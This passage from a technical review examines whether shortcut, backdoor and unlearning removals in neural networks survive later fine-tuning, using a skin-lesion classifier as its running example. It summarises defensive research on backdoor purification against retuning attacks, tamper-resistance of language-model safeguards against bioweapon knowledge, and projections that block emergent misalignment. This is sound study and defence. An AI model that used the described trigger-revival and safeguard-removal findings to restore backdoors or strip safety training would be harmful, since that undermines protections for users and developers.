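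Testing for lasting removal takes several runs, because the random seed alone can change the result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Zhou set a limit in advance, counting two models as equivalent if their answers were at most 0.03 apart. Two models with the same history and different seeds were 0.04 apart, so even identical training would have failed the test. Researchers should measure how much two controls differ from each other before claiming that a corrected classifier relearns "no faster" than the control.

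Qi and colleagues distinguish the worst case, in which an adversary looks for any setting that works, from the average case, in which an ordinary user removes a safeguard by accident. A hospital's update belongs to the average case, so researchers there can test the few settings that the hospital's engineers use and report how much the results vary.

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) score the whole fine-tuning run instead of only its end, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both perform the same at the end. Every 100 steps, up to 500, they multiply the model's error rate on bioweapons questions by its accuracy on general tests, then add up the products. TAR came last of eleven models because, although its error rate stayed high, its general ability had collapsed, which made the products small.

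However, the score is not compared with a control. Phi-3-Mini scored best of the eleven models, although it has none of the safeguards under test, and a model that never learned much about dangerous biology would also score well. The best safeguarded model scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama model 0.316, too small a gap to credit to the safeguard. Tests for a shortcut could usefully copy the practice of following the whole run and tracking clean accuracy, but they still need a control.

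### A test that needs no further training

Relearning curves take time to produce, and many hospitals will never train a control model. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, propose a quicker test that doesn't change any weights. It amplifies any trace of the shortcut that remains in the activations just before the head, then checks whether the head responds.

The first step finds a direction for the artifact within each class $c$. In the running example, the researcher takes labelled benign moles and subtracts their average activation $\mu_c$ from each one. A matrix $P$ picks out the component of the result that separates the classes from each other, and the test removes a share $\rho$ of it:

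$$\tilde h = (I - \rho P)(h - \mu_c), \qquad \rho = 0.5$$

The direction $u_c$ is the average of $\tilde h$ over stamped moles minus its average over unstamped ones, scaled to length 1. This is close to the artifact direction in P-ClArC.

The second step discards unreliable directions. It keeps $u_c$ only if the stamped and unstamped moles are far enough apart along it, relative to their spread, and each group has at least 20 examples.

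In the third step, the test amplifies each photograph's own deviation along the direction and passes the result to the original head:

$$h' = h + \beta\, u_c\,\big(u_c \cdot (h - \mu_c)\big), \qquad \beta = 2$$

With $\beta = 2$, the test triples the deviation, so a stamped mole that lies 1.5 above the class average along $u_c$ moves to 4.5. If the head's melanoma score has a weight of 0.4 along $u_c$, the score rises by 1.2, which may be enough to change the diagnosis. If the weight is zero, the score doesn't change. The test therefore separates suppression, where the head still responds to $u_c$, from decoupling, where it doesn't.

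Lu and Ji applied the test to ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds. A probe predicted the background within each class with 85.0% accuracy in the uncorrected network and 84.6% on average in seven corrected ones, so the corrections had deleted almost none of the background information. The test then showed large differences between the corrected networks. In the table, shortcut errors are conflicting images that the network classifies as the bird usually found on that background. The last two columns are in percentage points.

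| Network | Worst group, before | Shortcut errors, before | Fall in worst group | Rise in shortcut errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 11.8% | 53.2% | 7.3 | 35.9 |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3% | 17.3% | 3.0 | −7.0 |
| GroupDRO | 64.0% | 26.0% | 8.7 | 17.6 |
| A-SalUn | 20.6% | 34.3% | 12.8 | 39.4 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9% | 49.6% | 28.2 | 37.0 |

Balanced retraining starts again from the ImageNet weights with equal numbers of examples from every group. GroupDRO trains a network to do well on its worst group. A-SalUn and A-NegGrad+ are unlearning methods that Lu and Ji adapted to make the background hard to predict within each class. After Lu and Ji amplified the background direction, A-NegGrad+ classified only about 11% of its worst group correctly. Amplifying a random direction instead hardly changed accuracy, so the effect comes from the background direction.

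They also tested date stamps, which they added to melanomas more often than to other images in ISIC 2019. Balanced retraining again held up. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, lost 31.8 points on its worst group, compared with 9.2 on Waterbirds, so a method that does well on one dataset can fail on another.

Lu and Ji use two cut-offs to sort corrected networks. If a probe reads the artifact with less than 70% accuracy and the test lowers worst-group accuracy by less than 15 points, they infer deletion. When probe accuracy is high, a small fall suggests decoupling, and a large fall suggests a shortcut that training could easily restore.

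The result depends heavily on $\rho$. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 38.7 points at $\rho = 0$, 32.2 at the default of 0.5, and 1.9 at $\rho = 1$, where nearly every method would look safe. This is probably because the head relies mostly on the direction that separates the classes. Any remaining response to the stamp must then come from the part of the stamp signal along that direction, which $\rho = 1$ deletes. At $\rho = 0$, the test also amplifies some of the real difference between the classes, which can cause errors unrelated to the shortcut. In Lu and Ji's comparison, amplifying the class direction alone lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18.0 points, slightly more than the real test did on average, but raised shortcut errors by only 2.5 points. Nothing in the procedure identifies 0.5 as the right compromise.

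The result also depends on the chosen strength $\beta$. On CelebA, the average fall was 4.2 points at $\beta = 0.25$ and 32.2 points at $\beta = 2$. Tripling a trace is a stress test, and further training may never make the trace that large.

The fall in worst-group accuracy is also a poor measure for networks that start low. The uncorrected Waterbirds network is right on only 11.8% of its worst group, so it cannot lose 15 points, and the cut-offs would class this biased network as decoupled. They also miss A-SalUn for the same reason, although its shortcut errors more than doubled. The rise in shortcut errors is a better measure. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. In a two-class task, every shortcut error lowers accuracy on a conflicting group, so worst-group accuracy and the share of shortcut errors cannot add up to more than 100%, but for DFR on Waterbirds after the test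 they add up to 127.5%.

The test needs images with labels for both the disease and the artifact. In the invented test set at the start, which has 10 unstamped melanomas and 20 stamped benign moles, the melanoma class would not meet the requirement of 20 examples per group, so the test would leave every melanoma unchanged. The test also uses the true label to choose each image's direction, and that label isn't available in ordinary use. With the predicted label instead, the average fall on Waterbirds is 13.2 points rather than 16.5.

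Lu and Ji did not fine-tune any of the corrected networks on biased data, and nobody else seems to have done so, so it is unknown whether a large fall in this test goes along with a high savings score. A large fall is still useful to know about, since it shows that the old head will use the stamp again if the signal grows. A small fall is much weaker evidence of lasting removal, because the test keeps the head fixed and further fine-tuning almost always changes it.

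### Equal predictions, different features

In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) show how little it can take for a changing head to reveal hidden differences between an unlearned model and one retrained without the forgotten data. Here, the corrected classifier corresponds to the unlearned model and the control to the retrained one.

Suppose that both models give the same outputs on a set of $N$ images, but compute them from different activations $\phi_{\text{corr}}$ and $\phi_{\text{ctrl}}$. Each head then takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the same image $x_i$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, which is the same for both, their outputs on another image $x_j$ now differ by

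$$\eta\, g_i \,\big(\phi_{\text{corr}}(x_i) \cdot \phi_{\text{corr}}(x_j) - \phi_{\text{ctrl}}(x_i) \cdot \phi_{\text{ctrl}}(x_j)\big)$$

up to sign. The dot product measures how similar a model's activations are for two images, and therefore how far a lesson from one carries over to the other. Dolgova and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 squares this difference, divides out the step size and the gradient, and adds up the results over all pairs of images. The total equals the squared difference between the two models' full tables of similarities. Agreement survives every possible one-step update of the head only if the tables are identical.

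For example, a melanoma classifier might be corrected to ignore a date stamp. It still has two features, a lesion score and a stamp signal, but its head gives them weights of 1 and 0. The control has only the lesion score, with weight 1. The lesion score is 1 for a stamped melanoma and −1 for a stamped benign mole, and the stamp signal is 3 for both. Both models output the lesion score, so they agree on every photograph.

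Both heads take one step, with $\eta = 1$, on the stamped melanoma. Each model gives it a melanoma probability of 73%, so $g = -0.27$. The lesion weight rises to 1.27 in both models. In the corrected classifier, the stamp weight also rises, from 0 to $0.27 \times 3 = 0.81$. For the stamped benign mole, the control's output is −1.27, which is still benign. The corrected classifier's output is $-1.27 + 0.81 \times 3 = 1.15$, which is melanoma, so one step on one photograph has restored the shortcut.

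The stamp signal enters this calculation twice, once when the weight changes and once when the head uses that weight. If the signal were 1 instead of 3, the output would have moved by only 0.27, and the mole would still have been classified as benign. The change also depends on the size of the error. If the classifier had already given the melanoma a probability of 99%, the same step would have moved the output by only 0.09. This agrees with Fel and colleagues' analysis, in which a shortcut returns through the images that the model still gets wrong. Real learning rates are much smaller than 1, so the change would usually take many steps.

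A related lemma covers two models that share a head that cannot distinguish their activations. After a training step, the head still cannot distinguish them only if the difference between their activations is orthogonal to the activations of the training image. In the example, that difference is the stamp signal. Training the head on unstamped photographs, where the signal is zero, leaves the stamp decoupled, but training it on the first stamped melanoma reconnects the stamp. Decoupling therefore lasts only if the head stays fixed, the training images have no stamps, or the classifier has no remaining error on stamped melanomas to learn from.

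### When the control has features that the biased model never learned

Dolgova and colleagues also prove that weakening a shortcut may not be enough to match the control. Their example has a shortcut that always predicts the label and an XOR feature made of two inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Each input is $1$ or $-1$, and the label is their product. Neither input predicts the label alone, so a model has to combine them.

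The product $z_1 z_2$ gives the right label for the larger group of data and the opposite label for the smaller group, which is a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. Dolgova and colleagues scale the inputs so that the two groups cancel exactly, which makes the product look useless. A small network trained on everything therefore learns only the shortcut. The smaller group is then the data to forget.

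After retraining without that group, the product becomes the dominant feature and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison, although the shortcut still predicts every label. This happens however small $\varepsilon$ is. A network does not always favor a shortcut that predicts perfectly if it can make faster use of a real feature.

Unlearning methods that start from the biased network make this change very slowly or not at all. One method trains on the forgotten data with random labels. As training continues, the ratio of shortcut strength to product strength approaches $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$. If the forgotten group is 5% of the data, this ratio is 9.5, so the network still depends mostly on the shortcut. Adding ordinary training on the remaining data doesn't change the limit. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained balance, but if the shortcut is strong enough, it takes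 almost as long as retraining from scratch.

The construction is artificial. Its groups cancel exactly, its network was chosen to make the mathematics tractable, and its methods delete data instead of projecting out a direction. It still suggests one source of a head start. The control may have learned lesion features that the biased classifier never did, which would leave the control with smaller errors on stamped melanomas.

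### Measuring the features directly

To see whether such differences matter in ordinary networks, Dolgova and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small image model, on CIFAR-100 and made it forget 20 of the 100 classes. They compared eight unlearning methods, using 20 random seeds for each set of models. They extracted the main patterns in each set's activations and measured how many of the retrained models' patterns were missing and how many extra patterns remained.

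Then they froze each backbone, including the control's, gave it a new random head, and trained the head on the remaining data plus half of the forgotten images. Among most methods, the more the patterns differed from the control's, the further accuracy after relearning was from the control's on the forgotten images. The exceptions were the original model and one method that had hardly changed it, which formed a separate group. Some models relearned more than the control and others less, so a mismatch in patterns predicts how far accuracy will be from the control's, but not whether it will be higher or lower.

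Missing patterns also reduced accuracy on a new task. With a new head trained to recognise 102 kinds of flower, the retrained backbones reached 90.3% accuracy, the original ones 89.7%, and the unlearned backbone that had lost most of the control's patterns 75.5%. In a corrected skin-lesion classifier, an extra pattern might be the stamp, and a missing one might be the dark pigment that a crude projection removed with it. The classifier would then adapt badly to a new camera or disease even if the stamp never returned.

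For one method, SalUn, Dolgova and colleagues also added the missing patterns back and removed the extra ones, which moved the model's later behaviour towards the control's. Adding random patterns while removing the extra ones helped less. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation alone that the mismatch causes the deviation.

The experiment is only an analogy for shortcut removal, because its models had to forget whole classes rather than a link between an artifact and a label. It also takes a lot of compute, since it needs a set of retrained control models. A hospital with even one control can instead run the relearning curve, which directly measures the shortcut's return. Without a control, a nonlinear probe and the Association Restoration Test can still detect a poor correction before the next update, but passing both doesn't show that the correction will last.

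## Methods meant to make removal last

Some methods for keeping a removed shortcut from coming back change the weights before further training, others constrain that training, and one repairs the model after each update. Most come from research on planted triggers, unlearning or unwanted behaviour in language models, so the results apply only partly to a date stamp.

### Moving the weights further from the old solution

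After an ordinary correction, a network with a planted trigger lies just past the edge of the region where the trigger works. Path-Aware Minimization, the removal method that Min and colleagues designed, pushes the network further from that edge. It needs a copy of the backdoored weights $W_0$, some clean images, and images that carry a reconstruction of the trigger but have their true labels. Starting from $W = W_0$, it repeats these steps:

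1. Draw a small batch from both sets of images.
2. Take a step of length $\rho$ from the current weights back towards the backdoored ones:

$$\tilde W = W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}$$

3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $\tilde W$.
4. Use that gradient to update $W$.

For example, suppose a single weight controls the trigger. The weight is 10 in the backdoored network, and the trigger fails once it drops to 3. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the weight to 3 and stops, because the trigger images no longer cause any error. With $\rho = 2$, the method computes the gradient at a point 2 closer to 10, where the trigger still works, so the weight keeps falling until it reaches 1. Later training has to raise it by 2 before the trigger works again.

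The table gives the attack success rate after the retuning attack, averaged over the triggers, when 5% of the original training images were poisoned. The last column shows how many points of clean accuracy the network lost during removal.

| Dataset and network | Path-Aware Minimization | Exact purification | Clean accuracy lost, Path-Aware Minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.6% | 2.2% | 1.9 |
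| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 3.3% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 4.5% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 7.5% | 0.9% | 4.9 |

Min and colleagues report that the method lowers clean accuracy by about two points, which is right for CIFAR-10 but understates the loss on the larger datasets. The invisible trigger also returned to 14% on Tiny-ImageNet and in the ResNet-50. A larger $\rho$ makes the removal more durable but lowers clean accuracy, so they suggest choosing a value that keeps clean accuracy above a set limit, such as 92%. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.5 for two triggers and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not match $\rho$ to it this way, although the results changed little once $\rho$ exceeded 0.3. The method did much worse against the harder triggers in Zhu and colleagues' rerun.

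A hospital that knows about its date stamps does not have to reconstruct them, so it could use exact purification, which is simpler and held up better in every row of the table.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that distance from the old weights also matters when a network has to forget particular images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then made it forget 500 unusual photographs of airplanes. A network that has never trained on these photographs classifies about half of them correctly, so a much higher score shows that the network remembers them.

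Many unlearning methods brought accuracy on the 500 photographs down to about 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on only the remaining training images. With several methods, accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100%, while a network retrained from scratch without those photographs stayed at about 50%. This is direct evidence that an image classifier can recover something it seemed to have lost, even if it doesn't see it again. The effect was weaker when the fine-tuning images were new to the network. A hospital's new photographs are new to its classifier, so updating it on photographs without stamps would probably restore less than this experiment suggests.

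The networks that resisted relearning best were usually those whose weights had moved furthest from the original ones. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tested three methods that separate the two sets of weights on purpose:

- *Weight Distortion* adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the network by fine-tuning it on the data to be kept.
- *Weight Dist Reg* fine-tunes on the same data and adds a reward for distance from the old weights.
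- *Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning* raises the loss at the midpoint between the old and new weights.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning far better than earlier methods. Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning did less well, even though other researchers had developed it to make networks recognise things by different features, an aim close to removing a shortcut. It created a high barrier between the two networks but moved the weights only a short way. The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy.

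Fu and Gao's results seem to contradict this, because adding noise did not delay their trigger's return. But that noise left the trigger's direction in the weights. Weight Distortion adds noise and then trains on data without the forgotten images, which probably replaces more of the old solution. A large distance may therefore be a sign of thorough removal rather than its cause.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* repeatedly blends the model's weights with a random initialisation. After enough rounds, the weights are distributed like those of an untrained network.

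### Training a new network on the corrected one's outputs

An untrained network has no hidden traces of the shortcut, but it also can't do anything useful. *Distillation* gives it useful abilities by training it, as the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of an existing network, the *teacher*.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much the student's starting weights affect relearning. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a control on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs in both languages until the two nearly matched, and trained a randomly initialised student to imitate the same outputs. When they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the student learned it about as slowly as the control. The same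 happened when the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Matching a control's outputs is therefore not enough to make a corrected model relearn as slowly as the control.

In practice there is no control to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. The student minimises the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, averaged over training text $x$ that nobody has to label:

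$$\sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)}$$

The students relearned more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. Worse teachers led to worse results. In the arithmetic test, a teacher unlearned with RMU correctly answered 6.8% of the forgotten problems and 62% of the retained ones. For the best teacher, the figures were 1.3% and 80%, and its student resisted relearning better.

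Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model only partly before distilling the undamaged version into it:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a random initialisation. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but requires more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, UNDO relearned about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation and labels for 0.01% of the data. A forum post about the work, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, reports an example in which about 30% of the computation gave about 50% of the robustness. Shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked. This is consistent with Stone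 and Jupp's proof that, in linear networks whose weights have all shrunk, relearning some associations does not revive others.

The advantage was less clear on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model from which Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the pretraining data.

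They did not test a shortcut, and biased data would make distillation harder. Suppose a corrected teacher gives stamped melanomas a score of 0.9 and unstamped benign moles a score of 0.1. A student that uses only the stamp can match both scores, so distillation would teach it the shortcut again, even though the teacher ignores stamps.

One remedy would be to give the student each photograph twice, once with a stamp and once without. The teacher gives both copies the same score, so a student that relies on the stamp gets one of them wrong. The copies work like conflicting examples but need no diagnosis, because the teacher supplies the score. This only helps if the teacher ignores the stamp, since the student also learns any reliance on it that remains in the teacher's outputs.

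### Keeping the artifact out of training from the start

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, avoided the need for removal by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training text for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a more selective version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation used for training.

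The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (word pieces) of biology text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' knowledge of the topic unchanged, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, one of those later methods. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

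Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. It also seems to work less well for general tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect filtering works for precise knowledge that occurs in only a few documents. They also tried adding false statements about biology to the training data, a rough counterpart of conflicting examples, and found no convincing benefit.

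They did not test shortcuts either. A classifier trained without date stamps is in effect a control model, and it can still learn the stamp from the next batch of biased photographs. It would probably learn the stamp much faster than the filtered language models learned biology, because a date stamp is one simple pattern and biology is a large body of facts.

The loss is also greater for shortcuts than for text, since most of the melanomas have stamps. The hospital could crop a stamp out of the corner instead, but it couldn't crop out an artifact that affects the whole image, such as the colour cast in Camelyon17.

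### Controlling the later training

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, developed a method for language models that resembles a P-ClArC projection. It deletes the directions of chosen concepts from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model cannot use those concepts to fit the data. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Casademunt and colleagues found the directions by comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one, so the method first requires fine-tuning a model that learns the unwanted behaviour. The method reduced *emergent misalignment*, the fine-tuning side effect that Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried to block, by about a factor of ten.

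Nadaf tested a similar projection on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using directions found before any harmful fine-tuning. To find them, Nadaf had the model read the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and compared the activations. The table shows what happened when the model then learned to give bad advice.

| Intervention | Harmful answers on unrelated questions |
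|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Project out the reckless-speaker directions during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Project out the same number of random directions during fine-tuning | 27.5% |

The projection also stopped the model from learning the task. Its score for giving the kind of advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The result therefore doesn't show that a projection can block an unwanted side effect while still letting the model learn what was intended. In the skin-lesion example, the equivalent would be a classifier that ignores stamps but also fails to learn to recognise melanoma.

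Nadaf contrasts this hard projection with two soft penalties, which only discourage the model from using the unwanted directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty stopped working in the second epoch. When Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised the direction of an unwanted character trait, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Under Nadaf's projection, the harmful answers did not return in a second epoch.

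These experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't establish that projections generally last longer than penalties. The projection may also have held because the model could no longer learn the bad advice at all. On images, however, penalties beat projections at the middle of Fel and colleagues' trainable DINOv2.

Pushing activations past neutral can increase the behavior the method is meant to remove. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a smaller model away from a harmful direction during fine-tuning and saw the rate of harmful answers rise from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to steering that drove the signal negative, which training then compensated for. This is a reason to set a date-stamp signal to its typical value for unstamped photographs, as P-ClArC does, rather than reverse it.

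Whether the projection has to stay on after training depends on what the model had learned beforehand. Nadaf distinguishes projecting during fine-tuning from projecting while the model answers questions. The Qwen model did not give harmful answers before fine-tuning, so if the projection keeps it from learning to do so, there is no earlier behaviour to suppress afterwards. A corrected skin-lesion classifier has already learned the shortcut and would use it again as soon as the projection was switched off, so its projection has to stay on permanently.

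Adding a projection to a model that already has the behaviour may also do less than adding it before training. When Nadaf applied the projection to a fine-tuned model only while it generated answers, this removed 36% of the harmful answers. Nadaf also edited the weights of fine-tuned models to remove the behaviour, but the edits did not last. After one edit, injecting the reckless-speaker directions brought the behaviour back at the same dose as in the unedited model. About 97% of the signal had formed again in the directions the edit was meant to clear.

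Another method projects the gradients instead of the activations, so that training cannot change the weights along the chosen directions. In Nadaf's experiment, this had almost no effect, as 26.6% of answers were harmful with it and 26.7% without it. That fits Fel and colleagues' two-layer model, in which the shortcut returns along a different direction.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that works on the gradients. It finds the direction from the fine-tuning update itself, without labels for the concept, and aims to remove the false correlation while leaving the concept available to the model. This could be useful when the artifact also carries real information, as a patient's sex can in a medical diagnosis, but there is little reason to preserve a date stamp, which carries none.

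### Repairing the model after each update

An engineer who could not control an update can still edit its result. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, start from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, $\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}$. They use a singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest, and keep only the strongest $k$:

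$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{old}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to the input along $v_i$ and produces output along $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Suppose an update to the skin-lesion classifier has a part of strength 3 that responds to dark pigment and a part of strength 1 that responds to the stamp. Keeping only the stronger part removes the stamp from the update. If the strengths were reversed, this would keep the stamp and discard the pigment.

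Sun and Troitskii tested this on three language models and four text datasets, including CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of certain groups of people often appear with a "toxic" label. They measured the difference in accuracy between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that break it. Truncating the update reduced this gap by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than two points. They describe the best result, on CivilComments, as a fivefold reduction, but 68% is about threefold. The best settings kept between 5% and 20% of the update's parts.

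Removing the strongest parts instead lowered accuracy faster than it closed the gap, and keeping a random selection gave results in between, so the order of the parts matters. Fine-tuning with small LoRA adapters, which limit the number of parts from the start, did not reduce the gap. Even so, some of the reduction may come from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, and Sun and Troitskii did not measure how much.

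Choosing how much to cut also takes more information than the editing itself. Sun and Troitskii picked the best setting for each combination by comparing gaps on validation data balanced between the groups. A hospital would need enough conflicting examples to do the same.

They suspect that the strongest parts of an update hold the patterns that apply to most examples, while the remaining parts hold weaker and less consistent regularities. If so, the remaining parts are unlikely to hold a shortcut based on a date stamp, because the stamp is easy to detect and predicts the label for most photographs.

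Their artificial test case used a shortcut this strong, a marker added to every negative film review and to no positive one, so that it predicted the label perfectly. After fine-tuning, the model was about 51% accurate on balanced reviews. Truncation raised this to about 87%, but only by undoing nearly all of the fine-tuning. For the skin-lesion classifier, that would mean going back almost to last year's corrected version. The repair could remove the shortcut, but the hospital would lose most of the benefit of the update.

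Sun and Troitskii did not train the repaired models further. Since the repair does not change the incentive in the data to use the shortcut, the hospital should expect to repeat the repair after every update.

### Which method suits which owner

A hospital that controls the later training data can address the reason the shortcut returns. It can crop the stamps out of new photographs, paste stamps onto photographs of benign moles, or rebalance the groups. Rebalancing reduced bias in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments with little loss of accuracy. All three methods require knowing what the artifact is.

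A hospital that has to use the biased photographs but runs the training itself can leave the projection on, freeze the backbone and train only the head. If a new camera requires training the backbone too, the hospital can add a penalty on the stamp direction and re-estimate that direction often during training. It should then test the model on conflicting examples. If the model fails, truncating the update is worth trying.

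A company that sells the classifier to hospitals, which then update it themselves, doesn't control the data or training used in those updates. A projection offers little protection, because the hospital's engineers may remove it or train the layers below it. The company can only change the weights before it ships them. If it knows the artifact, exact purification needs the least computation of the methods supported by evidence. Distillation on stamped and unstamped copies might remove more of the shortcut, but it needs much more computation and hasn't been tested on shortcuts. Neither method stops the classifier from learning the shortcut again, so the company should also supply a set of conflicting photographs on which each hospital can test the classifier after every update.
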